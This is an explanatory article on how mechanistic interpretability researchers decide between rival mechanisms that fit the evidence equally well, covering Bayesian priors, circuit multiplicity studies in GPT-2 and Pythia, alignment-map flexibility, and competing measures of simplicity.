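# How interpretability researchers choose between equally supported mechanisms

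## What a tie between mechanisms is, and how a prior breaks it

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes, and nobody knows in advance what procedure the network will learn. Reading the weights afterwards does not help much. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already have every low-level fact about a network, but that these facts do not give them an understanding of the principles behind its behaviour. So researchers propose a mechanism, an account of the internal steps that lead from input to output, and test it by interfering with the network while it runs.

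Two or more incompatible mechanisms are tied when they fit all the evidence collected about equally well. A team then chooses which one to publish on some other basis, often a preference it has not written down. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by nearly thirty researchers, lists cases in which different teams explained the same phenomenon in different ways, and says that the field has commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

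### The basic terms

Philosophers of science use "mechanism" to mean a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that interpretability researchers are looking for mechanisms in this sense. One example is "find the last place where this word occurred, and copy the word that came next", which would explain how a language model continues a repeated phrase.

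A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French. Williams and colleagues warn that researchers also use the word for whatever carries that property inside the network, such as a single neuron or a pattern across many. Two teams can therefore agree that a network represents French and disagree only about where in the network it does so.

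A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers think produces one behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model tends to continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues attributed this to 26 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another, and sorted them into seven classes.

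Ablating a part means removing or neutralising it and observing what changes. For example, a researcher might set one head's output to zero and check whether the model still favours "Mary". In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and copies some of the internal values into a run on another input, the base. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying values from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied values carry whatever distinguishes the two prompts, but not necessarily what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

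Faithfulness measures how closely an explanation reproduces what the network does, including under such interventions. If the 26 heads pick "Mary" as often as the whole model does, with everything else neutralised, the circuit is faithful by that measure. Researchers may want more than matching outputs, since two sorting programs can return identical lists through different steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well.

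Interventions narrow that gap but do not close it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, observe that the same intervention effect may fit different accounts of what a part does. In their example from neuroscience, briefly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, yet after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so the loss of song was poor evidence about what the region itself contributes. The opposite error can occur in neural networks, where later components can partly compensate for an ablation, so an important part may seem to hardly matter.

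### Equal evidence leaves the prior in charge

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the role of preference exact. Write M₁ and M₂ for two rival mechanisms and E for all the evidence. Then

P(M₁ | E) / P(M₂ | E) = [P(E | M₁) / P(E | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)]

The left side is the posterior odds, how much more probable M₁ is than M₂ given the evidence. The last bracket is the prior odds, how much more probable M₁ was before the evidence. The bracket between them is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each mechanism. When the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

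Suppose a team starts out thinking M₁ is four times as plausible as M₂, then runs twenty ablations whose results both mechanisms predict equally well. The odds are still four to one. The results may be strong evidence against other mechanisms, but they don't change the odds between these two, and neither would two hundred more of the same kind. A single experiment whose outcome had probability 0.9 under M₂ and 0.1 under M₁ would change the odds to nine to four in favour of M₂. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict*, a page from an online framework for grading interpretability claims, calls a claim "underdetermined" when the evidence is about equally likely under all the competing hypotheses, so that priors determine their ranking.

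Hardly anyone in the field computes such odds, and many proposed mechanisms are too vague to imply a definite probability for an experiment's outcome. The rule is still useful for finding where researchers disagree. It also applies to unstated priors. A team that never considers a mechanism is treating its prior probability as zero, and no likelihood ratio can raise it.

### Three ways a tie can arise

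Sometimes two mechanisms are tied because nobody has run the experiment that would distinguish them. Mechanistic Validity gives the example of a circuit that completes docstrings, the blocks of text that document a Python function with one line for each of its arguments. The circuit might do "variable binding", tracking which name belongs to which position, or "positional copying", taking whatever name is at a fixed position. The proposed test is to reorder the names relative to the positions, so that the two accounts predict different outputs.

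The original paper, *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023), studied a small model trained on ordinary text and Python code (not GPT-2 small, where *Mechanistic Validity* places the circuit). In one example, a function has the arguments `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, the docstring has covered `load` and `size`, and the model must supply `files`. It succeeds about 75% of the time. Heimersheim and Janiak had already described three procedures that would produce the right answer. The model could take the name in the previous docstring line, find it in the function definition, and copy the name that follows it there. It could count, matching the third docstring line to the third argument. Or it could suppress every name that has already occurred twice and prefer the earliest of those left.

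They then added names to the function definition so that counting and suppression would both fail. For instance, with one extra name in front of load, the third argument is size and the earliest unsuppressed name is the added name, so only following the names leads to files. On these prompts, the model still chose the right name 56% of the time, against 17% by chance, so copying from a fixed position cannot be the whole mechanism. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* wrongly treats the two accounts as making identical predictions on every prompt tested.

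After the experiment, Heimersheim and Janiak were "quite certain" that the model implements both name-following and counting to some degree. This surprised them, since either would be enough, but they did not pursue the reason. They then studied name-following by itself, on the prompts that isolate it. The eight heads they identified reach 42% alone, and adding three more raises the figure to 58%. A comparison that allowed only name-following or counting, and not both, would have excluded the answer they came to believe.

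A tie can also arise because two accounts describe one process at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the algorithm's physical implementation. Accounts at different levels need not conflict. Williams and colleagues go further and deny that a network has one correct decomposition. In biology, a neuron's firing is a single step in one explanation, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither is more truly the mechanism than the other. Researchers then choose the description that suits their purpose.

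Geiger and colleagues describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the larger. Three internal units compute x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂, each replacing a negative result with zero, and the output is half their total. We can explain the network in terms of all three units, or we can merge the two subtractions into one quantity, the gap between the numbers, and say that the network adds the gap to the sum and halves the result. The two explanations agree under an interchange intervention. For example, if we copy the values of the two subtraction units from a run on 9 and 2, where the gap is 7, into a run on 3 and 5, where the sum is 8, both explanations correctly predict an output of 7.5.

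The description "check which number is larger, and output that one" looks like one more summary. Geiger and colleagues reach it by simplifying the same network a step further, and they treat it as an abstraction of that network. It gives the right output for every ordinary input but fails under the interchange just described. The copied values come from a run in which the first number was larger, so on this description the network should output the first number of the base, which is 3. The network outputs 7.5 instead. Because its prediction is false, the description is a rival account and not a higher-level restatement. Researchers therefore have to test whether two accounts are levels of one process.

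The hardest ties are those that no available experiment can break. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes it as a structural feature of reasoning from finite evidence rather than a fault of method. Neural networks may not escape it, even though researchers can set any internal value to any number they like, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Another example from Geiger and colleagues shows why. A network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. In between, two neurons hold the inputs in mixed form, like coordinates on axes rotated by 20 degrees, and the output unit reverses the rotation. On one account, the working parts are the neurons, each carrying a blend of both inputs. On another, they are two tilted directions, each carrying only one input. The accounts translate into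 each other without loss, so every intervention described in one has an exact counterpart in the other, and their predictions never differ.

If the two accounts claim nothing beyond their predictions, they differ only in notation, and Mechanistic Validity recommends merging them. If they also claim which parts the network really uses, they conflict, and interventions on this network cannot decide between them. Hu and colleagues raise a related problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that rewrite another network's activations (its internal values on a given input) as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They write that the resulting features are not a unique decomposition of the activations and so are underdetermined as mechanisms. A researcher can still use an SAE for prediction and control without believing that its entries are the model's real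 concepts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* recommends describing the whole set of surviving explanations and asking what further evidence, such as new interventions or unfamiliar inputs, would shrink it. Such evidence may become available later, and the tie would then be an ordinary question that an experiment could answer.

### Where the preferences enter

Researchers commonly favour mechanisms that are simple, with fewer parts or a shorter description, and sparse, with only a few parts active on any one input. They also favour mechanisms built from concepts that people recognise, and circuits that resemble those already found in other networks.

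A prior mostly influences the choice before anyone has two finished explanations to compare, starting with the hypotheses a team writes down. Heimersheim and Janiak's three candidates are all procedures a programmer might have thought of, and they modelled one of them, the suppression procedure, on part of the GPT-2 small circuit. The preference for sparsity enters through the search objective. Researchers train SAEs to keep few dictionary entries active at once, which Sharkey and colleagues say implicitly assumes that sparser decompositions are easier to interpret.

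Researchers often use simplicity to decide when to stop searching. Heimersheim and Janiak stopped once additional heads brought only small gains. Wang and colleagues used a criterion they call minimality, which requires every part of a circuit to affect its performance, at least when some set of the other parts is removed. They also used completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike when the same parts are removed from both. Adding parts can make a circuit more complete but less minimal.

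Researchers label components last, and familiarity can influence this step the most. A common way to name a component is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. Sharkey and colleagues object that this relies on the interpreter's prior beliefs and can project human concepts onto a network that uses unfamiliar ones. Researchers also draw labels from earlier circuits. Heimersheim and Janiak note that their "Argument Mover Heads" resemble the "Name Mover Heads" of GPT-2 small. Their definition of a circuit restricts the choice of mechanism more than any label does, because it requires a *small* subset of components that corresponds to a *human-interpretable* algorithm. This excludes a large and alien mechanism whatever the experimental results, which amounts to giving it a prior of zero.

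### Virtues and values

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish explanatory virtues, which make an explanation more likely to be true, from explanatory values, which are the properties researchers in fact reward. Researchers can reward a property that does not make an explanation more likely to be true, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the field to bring its values into line with the virtues.

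Their list of virtues combines four traditions in the philosophy of science. They take accuracy and the prior from the Bayesian tradition. Accuracy is the probability of the data given the explanation, and the prior is the probability of the explanation given background theory. Thomas Kuhn's account adds consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which means success with data that were not available when the explanation was made. They take falsifiability and being "hard to vary" from Karl Popper and David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would let it fit as well without added complexity. The fourth tradition favors explanations that appeal to general laws.

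Ayonrinde and Jaburi then assess four methods: clustering inputs or activations, SAEs, circuit analysis, and compact proofs, in which researchers convert an explanation into a formal guarantee about the network's performance. They find that these methods give ample weight to accuracy and falsifiability but neglect simplicity, general laws, unification (connecting disparate observations) and co-explanation (explaining observations jointly, beyond explaining each one separately). For example, researchers mostly study one circuit at a time, and they give two explanations no credit for sharing components across related tasks. SAEs do better on co-explanation because one dictionary has to account for all activations at a given layer, but researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary without a clear justification, which makes the explanations easy to vary.

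Ayonrinde and Jaburi list simplicity among the neglected virtues, even though SAE training pushes hard for sparsity, because they class sparsity as a count of parts, which is a weak form of simplicity. They regard how to measure simplicity properly as an open question. They rate compact proofs highest, where researchers look for a guarantee that is tight and takes little computation to verify. Accuracy and simplicity therefore both count, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

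Current methods most consistently reward accuracy and falsifiability, but these are of little use in choosing between tied mechanisms, which are about equally accurate by definition and may each be perfectly falsifiable. Most of the properties that could separate tied mechanisms are neglected by current methods, and in practice researchers rely on whatever version of those properties is built into their tools.

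Ayonrinde and Jaburi graded the methods by judgement, using their own three-step rubric, and they rely on general philosophy of science for the claim that their virtues lead to truth. Simplicity may have served astronomers well and still mislead someone studying a language model, because training doesn't necessarily produce a simple procedure. Testing whether any of the four preferences is a virtue in this field requires cases in which the true mechanism is known, either because the network is small enough to analyse completely or because the experimenters planted the mechanism. These cases must also contain a tie, because if the true mechanism fits the evidence better than its rivals, the evidence is enough to identify it without the preference.

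## How many rival explanations pass the same tests

Interpretability papers usually present one mechanism for a behaviour and seldom estimate how many others would have passed the same tests. In a network of a few neurons, researchers can list every candidate mechanism and count how many pass. Language models are far too large for that, so researchers repeat the analysis under different reasonable settings and check whether they find the same mechanism.

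### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on logic functions. Their main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Many combinations of simpler steps produce XOR, including these two:

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

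NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B))

The upper formula checks that at least one input is on and that not both are. The lower one checks whether both or neither are on, then reverses the answer. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 XOR formulas that use only AND, OR and NOT and are shallow enough for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. In one trained network of that size, four of the 56 passed the interchange test perfectly, including the two above.

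One network can support several formulas because a neuron outputs a number, while a logical step outputs 0 or 1. An explanation therefore has to state which numbers count as 1. In this network, one neuron's output is highest when both inputs are 0 and lowest when both are 1. If we put the cut-off at −0.003, the neuron is on unless both inputs are 1, so it computes NOT (A AND B). If we put it at 0.321, the neuron is on only when both inputs are 0, so it computes NOT (A OR B). Another neuron in the same layer follows the same pattern, so it can also be read as computing either function.

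Together, these two neurons can supply the parts of both formulas. We can read one neuron as NOT (A AND B) or, if we count its low values as 1, as A AND B. The same reversal turns the other neuron from NOT (A OR B) into A OR B. The two formulas are therefore arguably one method in different notation. It is harder to say this of explanations that place the steps in different neurons. One explanation assigns NOT (A AND B) to the first neuron and NOT (A OR B) to the second, and another swaps them.

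Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways that researchers use in practice. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every interpretation of the surviving neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activity. In their main example network, 85 circuits were perfect, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. In the algorithm-first search, they started from a formula and used interchange interventions to test which groups of neurons carry its intermediate steps. They tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect mappings, with at least one for each formula.

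The 45,543 readings passed a weaker test than the 159 mappings, because each gate only had to match what its neuron does on ordinary inputs. In some readings of the network with the cut-offs above, the two neurons in the second hidden layer always take opposite values on those inputs. The output neuron might then copy one of them, reverse the other, or combine the two in either of two ways, and all four accounts give the right answer every time. An interchange intervention on one of the two neurons could leave both on or both off, which never happens on ordinary inputs, and each account predicts a different pair of results for those two cases. Many of the readings are therefore tied only because the circuit-first search did not include interchange interventions. The 159 mappings are more troubling because they had already passed interchange tests.

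The totals also count two circuits as different if they differ by a single connection, so they overstate the number of really distinct explanations. But they also miss some circuits. In their larger set of experiments, Méloux and colleagues only searched circuits that leave out at least 30% of the network, because the number of possible circuits grows too fast to search them all.

In that larger set, as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

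Méloux and colleagues expected networks that perform more tasks to have fewer rival explanations, because they should have less spare capacity for each task. To test this, they trained networks with three neurons in each hidden layer to compute between one and six logic functions at once. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four functions, then levelled off above one. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which do many things at once, have fewer rival explanations than their size would suggest.

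Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too large to search in full, so they split it in two and searched only the last few layers, which have three neurons each. They found 3,209 circuits that reproduce what those layers do. Any working circuit in the earlier part can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. The problem therefore also occurs with more realistic data, although the part they searched was as small as the XOR networks. They add that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need just one explanation.

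### Changing the settings on a language model

In a language model, the evidence for a circuit depends on how researchers test the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. To ablate part of a model, researchers can replace its value with zero, an average, or the value from another prompt. They can do this to a whole component or a single connection, at every position in the text or only some.

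A circuit's score can depend heavily on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues reported that their GPT-2 small circuit for indirect object identification, which chooses "Mary" over "John", recovers 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues changed the ablation method, some scores rose above 100% and others fell below zero, which means that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely. Researchers use such scores to decide which parts to include, so a team with a different method might have published a different circuit.

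Even when a network's program is known, the correct circuit depends on how researchers ablate its connections. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) whose weights a compiler had written to carry out a given program. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. If a researcher sets the connection to zero, the network no longer carries out the program, so the connection belongs in the circuit. If the researcher swaps in the value from another input, nothing changes, so the connection doesn't belong. Both results are right, because setting the connection to zero tests whether the network needs it to do the task at all, while swapping its value tests whether it helps distinguish one input from another.

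In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices together while searching for circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small: the method for scoring connections, the ablation method, the source of the replacement values, the measure of success, the threshold that sets circuit size, the wording of the prompts, and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One scoring method failed to run, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the threshold, and the other 7,561 produced one each.

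A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each claim gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two claims picked at random differed 73.2% of the time. Only nine different claims occurred, so the highest possible figure was about 89%. The most common claim (41.1%) described a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next (28.5%) described a sparse circuit in the late layers. Even when the measure of success, the most influential of the seven choices, was held fixed, 59.4% of pairs differed.

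Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The model has 32,491 connections, and the analysis produced 2,492 circuits with 10 connections and 2,067 with 10,000. Pairs with one circuit of each size make up 18% of all pairs, and it is unsurprising that their descriptions differ. When Mahale removed size from the claim and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the claims differed in 27.1% of pairs. This is the fairest single figure for disagreement about where the behaviour happens.

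That average combines different results for large and small circuits. When the claim included the size label but only circuits with equal numbers of connections were compared, 27.5% of pairs differed overall. Circuits with 5,000 connections or more all gave the same claim, while at each smaller size between 34% and 58% of pairs differed. Random circuits of equal size differed in 42.3% of pairs, so the discovered circuits carry information about the model. Without the control for size, random circuits look more stable than discovered ones, but only because a large random circuit touches every component and always produces the same claim.

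The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model. The claims are also coarse, so two different labels do not always describe incompatible mechanisms. For a circuit with parts throughout the model, the label can switch from "early" to "late" when a few connections change.

### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Mahale's circuits had the same labels, but the median pair shared only 4% of its connections. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for such pairs in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They found one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, or 4.1% of their combined total. Each gets every test sentence right when the researchers set all other connections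 to zero. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three connections, and could remove any one of them and still find another good circuit.

One of the researchers' own results makes it doubtful that GPT-2 contains two independent mechanisms for the task. When they removed either circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though the rest of the model still contained more than 90% of the other circuit's connections. Neither circuit, therefore, takes over when the other is removed. The search may also have assembled a procedure that works in isolation but that the intact model does not use, since it could select whichever of some 32,500 connections produced the right answers.

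Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, that circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, on a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and must continue with D. They kept the task fixed and varied only whether the words they used were more or less common in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits with ACDC, a standard method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold.

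Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for rare and common words differed, but so did circuits extracted repeatedly for words of the same frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared about 39% of their connections, compared with 37% for two circuits from different bands. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits were not specialised for that band either. Adding them to the connections shared by all the bands raised accuracy on other bands by 81–97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, connections that appeared under at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy.

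They also ran interchange interventions on the whole model. In the four larger models, when they copied the internal state from a prompt with rare words into one with common words, or the reverse, the model gave the answer implied by the copied state at least 94% of the time. This is the best evidence for a single mechanism because it does not depend on any of the extracted circuits.

To check that these tests could detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two known procedures. Depending on the first word of the prompt, the model had to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six models used different components for the two procedures. In all six, connections specific to one procedure gave no benefit on the other.

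Bayat Makou and colleagues give three possible reasons why the circuits vary. The extraction method may be unstable, several small circuits may capture the same computation equally well, or the model may really contain several routes to the answer. Their results directly support the first two but leave the third open. If the model does contain several routes, two rival mechanisms would both be correct, as they seemed to be for the docstring model.

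Mahale replied to this objection by checking whether circuits succeed on the same examples. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, compared with 78–93% in the four larger models of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Mahale also computed Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and got 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

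This reply has three weaknesses. Mahale's smallest circuits were right on only about 51% of examples, so they are poor candidates for the mechanism. Kappa stayed low for the largest circuits too, but these were right about 95% of the time, which leaves few errors to compare. Two circuits could also share a mechanism and still fail on different examples if each lacks a different supporting part.

The agreement figures from Bayat Makou and colleagues are no more decisive. Their circuits in the four larger models were right on roughly 88–96% of examples. Two circuits with those accuracies and unrelated errors would agree on 79–92% of examples, almost exactly the range the study reports. Their case therefore rests on the transfer and interchange results, and Mahale did not run those tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept one extraction method with fixed settings and changed the inputs,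 while Mahale mainly changed the method. Repeated runs of one method may well find the same mechanism while different methods find different ones.

How different two circuits look also depends on how researchers select and compare their parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that in the Gemma-2 models, one scoring method selected largely the same components for every task, and exactly the same ones for Boolean logic and indirect object identification. Circuits for different tasks shared few individual neurons, except for one pair of tasks from the same benchmark. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found that two versions of a model shared most of their top ten attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads. The overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random.

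Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar effect in faithfulness scores, which can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the circuit leaves out. For the connections shared by all five conditions, this method gave accuracy 22 to 85 percentage points higher than a test that kept only the chosen connections.

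### With a flexible enough map, almost any algorithm fits

The candidates so far have been circuits or simple readings of single neurons, but a variable in a larger network may be spread over many neurons, as in Geiger and colleagues' example of two inputs stored along tilted directions. To test an algorithm on such a network, researchers need an alignment map, a reversible function that translates the activations into new coordinates, with separate coordinates for each variable. They then run interchange interventions in those coordinates, translate the results back into activations, and count a success when the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually find the map by training it to produce as many successes as possible.

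Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that the test means very little without such a limit, because under five assumptions a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. Besides solving the task, the network must keep all information about the input in every layer, be able to produce every output from each layer given suitable activations, and have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The possible inputs must also be countable, as all finite texts are. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions hold at least approximately for language models, though they note exceptions.

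If a layer keeps all the information about the input, an unrestricted map can identify the network's input, calculate the value the algorithm's variable would have, and write that value into its own coordinates. After the swap, the map can translate back to whatever activations make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The map itself is then computing the algorithm, so passing the test gives no evidence about how the network reaches its answers.

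A proof that such a map exists does not show that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. They took Pythia models with random weights and tested a simple algorithm for indirect object identification, whose one internal variable records the order of the two names. With a flexible non-linear map, the interchange interventions succeeded 100% of the time on test sentences. The same algorithm also fitted trained models that were too small to do the task. In a small network built to compare pairs of numbers, interventions with a flexible map succeeded over 80% of the time before the network was trained. But for an algorithm that only carries one of the inputs forward, the success rate stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

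The results looked much more sensible with linear maps. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, success rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability at the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. But the restriction to linear maps was an assumption, so these results don't establish that linear maps find the model's real mechanism. The restriction gives zero prior probability to every mechanism that stores its variables in a non-linear way, and that prior is a large part of why rival algorithms are excluded. Sutter and colleagues say that their intuition favours the linear view in this case, but that they cannot justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may do part of the task itself.

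The evidence for the linear prior is mixed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear representation for a variable with a causal role. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations, and researchers disagree about whether a model trained on the board game Othello does too. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that some concepts are non-linear. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as linear. Both papers cite work by Engels and colleagues on features that need more than one dimension. Sutter and colleagues count these features as evidence against linearity, while *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes them as linear. The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence for linearity than it seems, because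 researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to find a non-linear variable.

Another way to limit the maps is to test them on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with none of those names, its success rate dropped to a low level. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way of reading the model. This kind of test can reject a map without assuming that the network's representations are linear, but Sutter and colleagues do not show that it would rule out all but one algorithm.

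## The case for preferring the simplest explanation

Researchers who find several circuits that reproduce a behaviour equally well usually prefer the smallest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite seven earlier papers for the convention that smaller circuits are easier to interpret. But a circuit can be easy to interpret without being the one the network uses. Simplicity is a reason to believe a mechanism is the real one only if simpler mechanisms are true more often. Testing that first requires a definition of "simpler".

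### What counts as the smallest circuit

Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts. Part 1 computes x₂. Parts 2 and 3 both compute x₁, parts 4 and 5 both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and part 6 always gives 0. The network outputs the XOR of all six. The duplicates cancel, so the output is simply x₂. Several smaller sets of parts give the same output, and each definition of "minimal" accepts a different one:

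| Definition | Requirement | Circuit that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | Parts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | Parts 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

In the toy network, part 1 copies x₂, while parts 2 and 4 recover x₂ by cancelling x₁, so these two circuits are rival mechanisms with no parts in common. A typical search goes through the network and deletes each part whose removal does no harm. Hadad and colleagues prove that even repeating this until every remaining part is essential guarantees only a locally minimal circuit, which in the toy network could be three times the size of the smallest one.

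Wang and colleagues deliberately used a weaker minimality criterion for GPT-2 small, one that does not require the smallest working circuit. They imagine a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and combines their results with OR. Either circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, so the smallest working circuit leaves out half the mechanism. Their criterion accepts the two circuits together, because each part matters once the other circuit is removed. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When they removed all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They included eight of these backup heads in their circuit, although the smallest faithful circuit would not need them.

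The size of the smallest circuit also depends on how well the circuit has to work. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that passes an interchange test at a chosen success rate. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. At a required success rate of 90%, the smallest set had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one. On the name-completion task, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, needed two each. At a required rate of 95%, some of those five needed three.

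### Three measures of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation. Conciseness is its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down in a given code. Complexity, in Kolmogorov's sense, is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation.

These measures can rank the same explanations differently. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) represents GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,491 edges. Suppose one explanation is a circuit of 200 edges scattered through this graph, and another is a circuit of all 432 edges from the attention heads of one layer to those of the next. The scattered circuit has fewer parts and takes fewer bits to list edge by edge. But the larger circuit is simpler by the shortest-program measure, because one line of code can generate its 432 edges, while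 the 200 scattered edges probably have no program much shorter than a list of them.

Each measure has drawbacks. Parsimony depends on what we treat as one entity, and it counts an elaborate part the same as a trivial one. No general procedure can find the shortest program, and its length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the size of a translator between them, but for short explanations this change could exceed the difference between two rivals. Methods mostly use description length because it is easy to calculate once someone has chosen a code, but choosing the code is difficult.

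### Every code contains a prior

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard result that links codes to probabilities. If no message in a code is the beginning of another, the code corresponds to a probability distribution in which a message of L bits has probability 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the probability. Conversely, any distribution gives a code whose lengths match its probabilities to within one bit. Choosing the explanation with the shortest description is therefore the same as choosing the one with the highest prior probability under the matching distribution.

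Suppose two circuits in GPT-2 small pass every test equally well. One has 200 edges, and the other has the same 200 plus one more. Suppose also that stating the size of either circuit costs the same number of bits. If we list the edges by name, each name has to pick out one of 32,491 possibilities, so the extra edge costs

log₂ 32,491 ≈ 15 bits,

which means prior odds of about 32,000 to 1 against the larger circuit.

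But a list also records the order of the edges, which means nothing in a circuit. If we code the circuit as an unordered set, the description of 200 edges shrinks from about 2,998 bits to 1,751. The extra edge then costs

log₂ [(32,491 − 200) / 201] ≈ 7.3 bits,

or odds of about 160 to 1. The numerator is the number of edges we could add. We divide by 201 because any of the 201 edges could have been the one added last.

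We could also write one bit for every edge in the model, 1 if it belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Every circuit then takes 32,491 bits to describe, so the extra edge doesn't make the description longer.

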